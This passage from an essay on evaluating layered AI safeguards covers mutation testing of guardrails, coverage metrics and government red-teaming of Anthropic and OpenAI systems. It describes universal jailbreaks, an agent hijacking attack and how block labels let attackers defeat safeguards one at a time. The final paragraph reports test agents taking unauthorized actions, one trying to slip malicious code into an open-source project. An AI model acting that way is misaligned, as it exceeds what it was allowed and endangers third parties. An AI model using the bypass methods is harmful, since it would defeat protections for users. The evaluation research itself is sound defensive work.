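Shin, Yoo and Bae (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion*, proposed a stricter standard for this situation. Their distinguishing criterion requires every mutant to have a pattern of detections different from every other mutant's and from the original program's. The score is the number of distinct patterns, including the original's, divided by the total number of programs (the mutants plus the original). In their small example, a single test detects all four mutants, which gives a mutation score of 1 but a distinguishing score of 0.4. Adding two more tests raises the distinguishing score to 0.6 and then to 1.

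The attack families in the table produce four distinct patterns for five versions of the stack, so the distinguishing score is 0.8. Adding a fourth family that gets past both filters would raise the score to 1, because only the model could stop those attacks. Their success rate would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 when the model weakens but stay at 0.75 when the output filter is off. Detecting that rise takes about 100 attacks per version. The comparison with exams gave another reason to use attacks that defeat every safeguard except one.

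For safeguards, the criterion is slightly stricter than a tester needs. If two mutants of the input filter shared a pattern, the tester could still tell which safeguard to examine. In the table, the ordinary attacks would detect the loosened filter in only about half of all runs. In those runs, its pattern would match that of the disabled filter, which would lower the distinguishing score without making the diagnosis less accurate.

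Shin and colleagues tested the criterion on 352 real faults in Java programs. Test sets that fully met it detected 1.33 times more unseen faults than sets that met the ordinary criterion, but were 1.56 times larger. For sets that met the criteria only in part, the ratios were 8.63 for faults detected and 3.14 for size. Larger sets tend to find more faults, so some of the benefit probably comes from size. The results also cover only detecting faults, not locating them.

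A follow-up study, *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Prioritization Techniques* (2017), used both criteria to decide which tests to run first and found that no single technique was best for all faults.

A second remedy, the DDU metric, does measure how well tests help to locate faults, and it needs no mutants. Perez, Abreu and van Deursen (2017), in *A Test-suite Diagnosability Metric for Spectrum-based Fault Localization Approaches*, start from a table with a row for each test and a column for each component, showing which components each test involves. DDU is the product of three properties of that table, each running from 0 to 1:

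- Density is highest when half the cells are filled, so that each test divides the components about evenly into involved and not involved.
- Diversity is the probability that two tests chosen at random involve different combinations of components.
- Uniqueness is the number of distinct columns divided by the number of components.

Components with identical columns form an ambiguity group, and no ranking based on the table can separate them.

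To apply the metric to attacks, we can count a safeguard as involved if the attack leaves it in place. The ordinary attacks then involve all three safeguards, the second family involves the model and the output filter, and the third involves only the input filter. The model and the output filter have identical columns, so uniqueness is 2/3. The density term is 0.67 and diversity is 1, so DDU is 0.44. Adding the fourth family raises uniqueness to 1, the density term to 0.83 and DDU to 0.83.

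A tester can do this calculation before sending any attacks. The result is reliable only if the tester has correctly assumed which safeguards each attack family defeats, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's transfer matrix gives little reason to trust such assumptions without testing them.

Computing DDU from the record of which safeguards ran would give a misleading answer. For the 100 ordinary attacks, the three columns differ because fewer attacks reach each later safeguard, so uniqueness is perfect and DDU comes to 0.30. But every breach involved all three safeguards, and the Ochiai ranking still reflects only their order. DDU rises when columns differ, even if the differences come entirely from the structure of the system.

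For programs, optimizing DDU does make faults easier to locate. Perez and colleagues used a tool to generate one set of tests to maximize DDU and another to maximize branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise. Over 186 real faults, the DDU tests reduced the effort of locating the fault by 34% on average and did better in 77% of cases. The comparison left out faults for which the tool produced no usable or failing tests, so it measures how well tests locate a fault once they have detected it. The DDU tests also had lower median branch coverage, 75% compared with 85%. An evaluator who chooses attacks only for their diagnostic value could likewise miss faults that a broader set would detect.

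### Whether mutants resemble real faults

A mutation score is useful only if attacks that detect artificial faults also tend to detect real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined this by looking for coupling between 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants in five Java programs. A real fault is coupled to certain simple mutants when the tests that detect those mutants also detect the fault.

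They found coupling for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for code coverage.

They did not account for the number of tests. When Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, the correlation between mutation score and detection of real faults in C and Java programs became weak. A larger test set detects more mutants and more real faults, so both counts can rise together even if neither predicts the other. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

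Papadakis and colleagues nevertheless found that the test sets with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. They conclude that mutants are good guides for improving tests, but that mutation scores correlate weakly with a test set's ability to find real faults. All three creators of the distinguishing criterion were on the team, and the paper lists the earlier study of that criterion among those that did not control for test set size.

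For attack sets, this is a reason to use the surviving mutants to decide which attacks to add, and to give less weight to the score itself. If an attack set can't detect the removal of the output filter, it needs more attacks that reach that filter. A difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would mean little if the attack sets were different sizes.

Mutants probably miss some safeguard failures, just as they miss 17% of real software faults. As with fault localization, no mutant can represent a subject that nobody assigned to any safeguard, and disabling a filter is a poor way to simulate one with gaps.

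Operators could make mutants more realistic by following ACH, which models its faults on ones that engineers have already found. For example, they could build a guardrail that ignores text inside images, or one that misses indirectly worded requests, both weaknesses that earlier studies found in real guardrails. An attack set of blunt text requests might easily detect a disabled guardrail but would miss both mutants.

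Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests ACH wrote and judged 36% to be relevant to privacy, the concern the tests were meant to address. Of its 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so selecting tests by line coverage would have discarded nearly half. This supports using mutation rather than coverage to find missing tests, although Foster and colleagues planted the faults themselves and do not show that the tests later caught real ones.

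### Coverage measured inside the model

An alternative to planting faults is to measure how much the model's internal activations vary across the attacks. Earlier methods for small neural networks counted how many neurons a test set activated. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that such counts work poorly for language models, because most neurons are unrelated to safety and almost any new wording changes which ones activate.

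RACC first runs a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and records its hidden states, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer. A statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which those states vary. Wei and colleagues treat these directions as safety concepts. Each test prompt then gets a score for each concept:

concept score = direction · (hidden state of the prompt − average hidden state of the calibration set)

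Six criteria turn these scores into a coverage figure for the whole set of prompts. Some measure coverage of individual concepts, and others of combinations of concepts.

Wei and colleagues want any such measure of coverage to rise when the set gains prompts that produce harmful answers, but not when it gains harmless prompts or rewordings of prompts it already contains. In their experiments on several models, RACC met these conditions better than the neuron counts did.

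The first condition would correct a weakness of the mutation score, which a tester can raise by sending the same attacks more often. But RACC does not show whether an attack set would reveal a broken safeguard, because it measures how the model represents prompts and does not cover guardrails outside the model. Two attack sets could have equal coverage even if one gets past the input filter and the other is blocked entirely, so that it tests nothing behind the filter. The two measures would work best together, with RACC used to check that the attacks vary and mutants used to check that they can detect a fault.

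RACC also needs the model's hidden states, so an outsider can't apply it to a commercial system. An outsider could calculate it on an open model instead, but would have to assume that both models represent harmful requests in similar ways.

### Studies that mutate safeguards

Three studies from October and November 2026 make mutants of safeguards. All three concern AI agents that use outside tools.

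The work on the BARBICAN gateway comes closest to the definition used here. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treat one stage of the gateway as the code to mutate and the benchmark as the test set. Their mutants return the fixed verdicts described earlier, random verdicts at the stage's usual rate, or the stage's real verdicts shuffled among the inputs. They count a mutant as detected if the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.05, and they also report whether the mutant was better or worse than the original.

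Their analysis separates some of the reasons a mutant might survive. If the stage's verdicts affect few final decisions, a mutant may decide a few inputs differently and still be about as accurate, so the benchmark detects it only by luck. The stage may instead be no better than chance at judging the inputs it receives, so random verdicts do as well as its own. In both cases the benchmark may still be good. A mutant that does better than the original is particularly useful because it shows that the safeguard itself needs repair.

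Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of ten workflows in which several AI agents divide up a task. In one workflow, the software prevents an agent that answers common questions for an airline from changing seat bookings. Some mutants relax or remove such restrictions. The researchers ran each test three times on the original workflow and on each mutant and took the majority result, which required 29,601 agent runs in all.

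One study compared three ordinary test sets with a reference set designed to exercise every part of the workflow, which detected every mutant. The best ordinary set detected 72% of mutants when detection relied on changes in how the agents worked together, but only 56% when it relied on whether an agent made a forbidden call. Mutants that removed a restriction were the hardest to detect, and the ordinary sets caught between 19% and 28% of them.

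In this system, removing a restriction is not enough to make the forbidden call succeed, because the tool stays unavailable until another change allows it. The fault therefore appears mainly in the record of blocked calls, which an outsider would not have.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, Shaw's own system for checking an agent's actions against a written policy. Two separately written engines evaluate each request, and the system refuses to decide if they disagree. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share. Of those that loaded, 66% caused the engines to disagree on at least one test, while 25% survived every test. Shaw did not remove equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of faults the tests would miss.

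Shaw found that in 97 of 217 cases where a planted fault dropped part of a request, the decision stayed the same and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the fault. A black-box tester who saw only decisions would have missed 45% of these cases. Shaw also found that five mutants in the shared code affected both engines alike, so comparing the engines did not reveal them. The tests caught these mutants only because someone had written the correct answer in advance. Comparing two safeguards has the same limitation when both depend on the same faulty component.

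The policies in the last two studies are explicit rules, so a test usually has a definite right answer, which jailbreak tests seldom have. No study published by the end of November 2026 appears to have used mutants to score a set of jailbreak attacks on a stack that combines a model's trained refusal with guardrails.

### Substitutes for a system outsiders can't change

An outsider can't mutate a provider's stack, so the obvious alternative is to build a substitute from open models and guardrails, mutate that, and assume the attack set would do equally well on the real target.

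Matching the target's overall success rate isn't enough to justify that assumption. The alternative stack from the earlier comparison has the same success rate as the original, 0.12, but different pass rates of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50. The next table shows what 200 ordinary attacks per version would reliably detect.

| Safeguard removed | Attacks needed, original stack | Detected with 200? | Attacks needed, alternative stack | Detected with 200? |
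|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | about 12 | Yes | about 2,000 | No |
| Model's own refusal | about 1,200 | No | about 35 | Yes |
| Output filter | about 2,000 | No | about 160 | Yes |

The same attacks score 1/3 on one stack and 2/3 on the other, and they detect different mutants. An evaluator who used the alternative stack as a substitute for the original would wrongly conclude that the attacks can detect a missing output filter in the original.

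The evaluator could make the substitute more credible by sending every attack family to both systems and adjusting the substitute until all the success rates agree. In this example, the targeted attacks would immediately distinguish the two stacks. But that depends on the targeted attacks working as intended on the real target, which the evaluator can't check.

Using several substitutes that differ in whatever the evaluator doesn't know, such as the model, the order of the safeguards and how strict each one is, would also help. A set of 2,100 ordinary attacks would probably detect each of the three removals in both stacks above, so its adequacy would not depend on which stack resembled the target. If the score varied widely between substitutes, the evaluator would have no basis for choosing one score over another.

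The substitutes also need to be about as strict as the target. Suppose the target has two safeguards that each independently let through 1% of attacks, so 0.01% of attacks succeed. About 800 attacks per version would be enough to detect the complete removal of one safeguard. But if that safeguard's pass rate only doubled to 2%, detecting the change would take about 235,000 attacks per version. A substitute with weak safeguards would make the same attack set look far more sensitive than it is against the target.

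The best evidence would come from changes to the real system. When a provider announces that it has replaced a safeguard, an outsider who sent the same attacks before and after can check whether the set detected the change. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 offered such an opportunity because the company said what the classifier was meant to block and how often it did so. One such test would cover only one safeguard and one direction of change, and the provider might have altered other parts at the same time. Still, if a substitute had correctly predicted which attack families would be affected, the evaluator would have some reason to trust its other predictions.

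## Evaluations with partial access to the safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have let two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do some things a black-box tester can't. Both bodies test the companies' systems under voluntary agreements. The companies described this work in September 2025, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*.

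The calculations on the three-safeguard example are again original illustrations.

### What the testers received and found

Anthropic gave both institutes access to its classifiers. OpenAI gave AISI the access listed in the table for tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

| Kind of access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with fewer safeguards | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Models with some guardrails removed; selected safeguards and account bans switched off |
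| Information from inside the safeguards | Classifier scores, in real time | The written reasoning of its safety monitors |
| Documents | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, prohibited requests and grading criteria | Details of safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |

All the faults that Anthropic describes were in its classifiers. One weakness let harmful material past early versions entirely, and Anthropic patched it. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, exposed a more general gap, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. It is unsurprising that the faults were in the classifiers, because Anthropic had given the institutes those to test.

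AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. These fixes are only weak evidence of which component was at fault.

The clearest case of localization is a set of configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. From outside, this looks the same as a filter that reads the material and wrongly allows it. But retraining the filter would not fix the faults, just as more training on text would not have helped WildGuard with requests that arrived as images. OpenAI cites finding these faults as a benefit of testing the whole product end to end. A tester who examined only the classifiers could have missed them.

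CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, shows that a failure may have no single location. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other security measures made them useless. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The software vulnerabilities did little harm until the AI-based protections also failed, so a report that named only one of these failures would have been incomplete.

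Both companies say the extra access made vulnerabilities easier to find. Neither traces a case step by step from a breach to the faulty component, so we can't tell how much the scores or the switched-off safeguards helped with localization.

### Reports from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) distinguishes the model's behavior from the classifier's in one set of tests. Experts testing the safeguards against biological misuse got past the model's own refusals, but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. The final stack blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testers had found and verified. Testers with only black-box access would have seen the block but could not have told that the model's refusal had failed.

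The card gives less detail about a breach of the cyber safeguards. In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Both the model and the monitor outside it must have let these requests through. In the monitor, a fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges how dangerous that text is. If the classifier missed the subject, the second stage never saw the text, and improving that stage would not help. OpenAI does not report which stage failed. It updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem.

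Anthropic's two versions of one model come closer to a controlled comparison. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The classifiers and the switch to the weaker model therefore remove most of Mythos 5's advantage on those tests. However, capability tests don't try to evade the classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifiers perform under attack.

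CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic added the new classifier in response to Amazon's report. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong. A before-and-after test could isolate the new classifier's contribution, but a favorable judgment of both versions doesn't show what that contribution was.

### Cases without denominators

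These reports show that evaluators with more access can sometimes identify which safeguard failed. They don't show how often evaluators succeed, or which safeguards fail most. OpenAI does not say how many of AISI's reports fell into each category of repair, and Anthropic gives no counts or success rates. Either account would probably not include attempts at localization that produced a wrong answer or no answer.

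The kind of access also influences which faults testers find. Testers who can see classifier scores will tend to find weaknesses in classifiers, and, as OpenAI acknowledges, real attackers may be unable to exploit some of them. Toward the end of AISI's work, developing a universal jailbreak set off many moderation flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off the bans.

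The companies chose what to publish about their own products, and the institutes' statements add little. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the AI Security Institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but this finding does not compare the systems' components.

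Developers can produce better figures. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy if the model's own training were the only safeguard. OpenAI expects the other safeguards to lower that rate in use, and a matching figure for the complete system would show how much they lower it.

### What each kind of access settles

The least access an evaluator could receive is a label naming the safeguard that blocked each request. In the three-safeguard example, labels would show which safeguard blocked each of the 88 stopped attacks, but not whether the model or the output filter would have stopped the 80 that the input filter blocked. An evaluator who assumed that the safeguards were independent would predict 60 breaches without the input filter, up from 12.

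Verdicts from every safeguard on every request would test that prediction. To provide them, the developer would have to keep running the later safeguards after an earlier one had blocked a request. Suppose the records show that, of the 80 requests the input filter blocked, the model would have refused 50 and the output filter would have blocked the answers to another 18. Only the remaining 12 would have got through without the input filter, so removing it would raise the number of breaches to 24, far below the predicted 60.

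When the model refuses, the output filter checks only the refusal, so these records don't show whether the filter would have stopped a harmful answer to the same request.

Verdicts also do little to explain the 12 breaches, because every safeguard allowed them. Scores are more useful. Suppose the output filter blocks any response that scores 0.50 or more, and the evaluator sees these scores for the breaches:

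| Output filter's score | Breaches | Likely problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.49 | 5 | The threshold is slightly too high | Lower it and accept more false alarms |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | The filter doesn't recognize the harm | Retrain the filter |
| No score | 3 | The response never reached the filter | Correct the configuration |

A black-box tester would see 12 identical breaches. A tester who also has the scores can sort them into groups that need different repairs, but still can't tell whether it is better to repair the output filter or the model.

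An evaluator can directly measure the effect of removing a safeguard by testing a version of the system with that safeguard switched off (a mutant, in the sense used earlier). A helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, also lets the evaluator get the missing verdicts, because it writes answers that can be run through the output filter. Those answers may differ from what the deployed model would write under attack.

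Testing one reduced version is not enough, because a safeguard's apparent value depends on which other safeguards are running. The next table continues the example, assuming the unprotected model would answer all 100 attacks harmfully.

| Safeguards running | Breaches, of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Input filter only | 20 |
| Model's refusal and output filter | 24 |
| All three | 12 |

The input filter prevents 80 breaches if it is the first safeguard added and 12 if it is the last. Both figures are correct, and a range of versions from unprotected to fully protected, like the one Anthropic provided, could give either, depending on the order in which the developer adds the safeguards.

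Running each safeguard alone also shows the evaluator directly which safeguards would stop a request when two or three of them would each do so. Attacks on one safeguard at a time do not resolve this case.

Full access to the internals would let an evaluator examine a filter's training data and make small changes to the filter, as mutation-based localization requires. This might explain why the output filter gave four of the breaches such low scores. For example, its training data may have contained nothing on their subject. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that no external evaluator had piloted full access to a closed model's internals, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models.

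To tell which safeguard should have stopped a breach, an evaluator needs a statement of what each safeguard is for. A single document could provide this, but full access to the system's internals, including its weights, would not. Evaluators can use the lists of prohibited requests that Anthropic shared to decide whether an answer counts as a breach, but the lists alone don't show which safeguard should have stopped it.

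### The dispute over access for auditors

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than inputs and outputs. One reason is that black-box access makes faults hard to localize. Engineers routinely trace faults by studying components separately, but a black-box auditor can't study an input or output filter apart from the rest of the system. They also point out that the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor tries, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the tested cases without correcting the underlying flaw. They warn that a weak audit may do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

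"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for two kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and activations and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives them documents, data and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that black-box tests give concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. That evidence is an advantage over tests of reduced versions, since users never encounter a system with its output filter switched off. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues as directly as the titles suggest.

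The two sides may also mean different things by "black-box". Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, class switching classifiers on and off as black-box access, seeing the classifiers' responses as grey-box access, and inspecting the classifiers fully as white-box access. The three-safeguard example uses a stricter definition, under which all of these go beyond black-box access. An evaluator with switches, verdicts and scores can resolve most of the ambiguities in the example, and a developer can provide all three without releasing any weights. The argument over weights therefore matters less for finding a failed safeguard than for finding hidden capabilities.

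Developers have good reasons to be careful even with this intermediate access. The first is that information about blocks helps attackers as much as auditors. Suppose an attacker has ten possible disguises for each of three safeguards, only one of each ten works, and the disguises can be combined freely. Finding the right combination could take 1,000 attempts without labels but at most about 30 with them, because the attacker can work on one safeguard at a time. Scores would help even more, and Anthropic says they enabled the government testers to refine their attacks.

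This is a strong argument against showing detailed labels to every user, but a weaker one against showing them to vetted evaluators. Withholding labels also hides less than it once did, because Hackett and Garraghan can usually tell a guardrail's block from a model's refusal without labels.

Outside access could also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can infer details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees who change jobs may pose a greater risk. They also suggest that companies may want secrecy because an audit might expose poor performance and create legal liability.

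Both papers propose practical protections. Auditors could run tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare the second option to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses the same problem for a taskforce on secure access.

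Time is also a constraint, because attacking several versions of a stack takes longer than attacking one. AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Versions without safeguards can also be dangerous to test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes AISI tests of AI agents with internet access and the providers' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, but a human rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations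 and tightened its containment and monitoring. It also kept its latest model out of the UK's pre-release testing, which a developer can do when access is voluntary.
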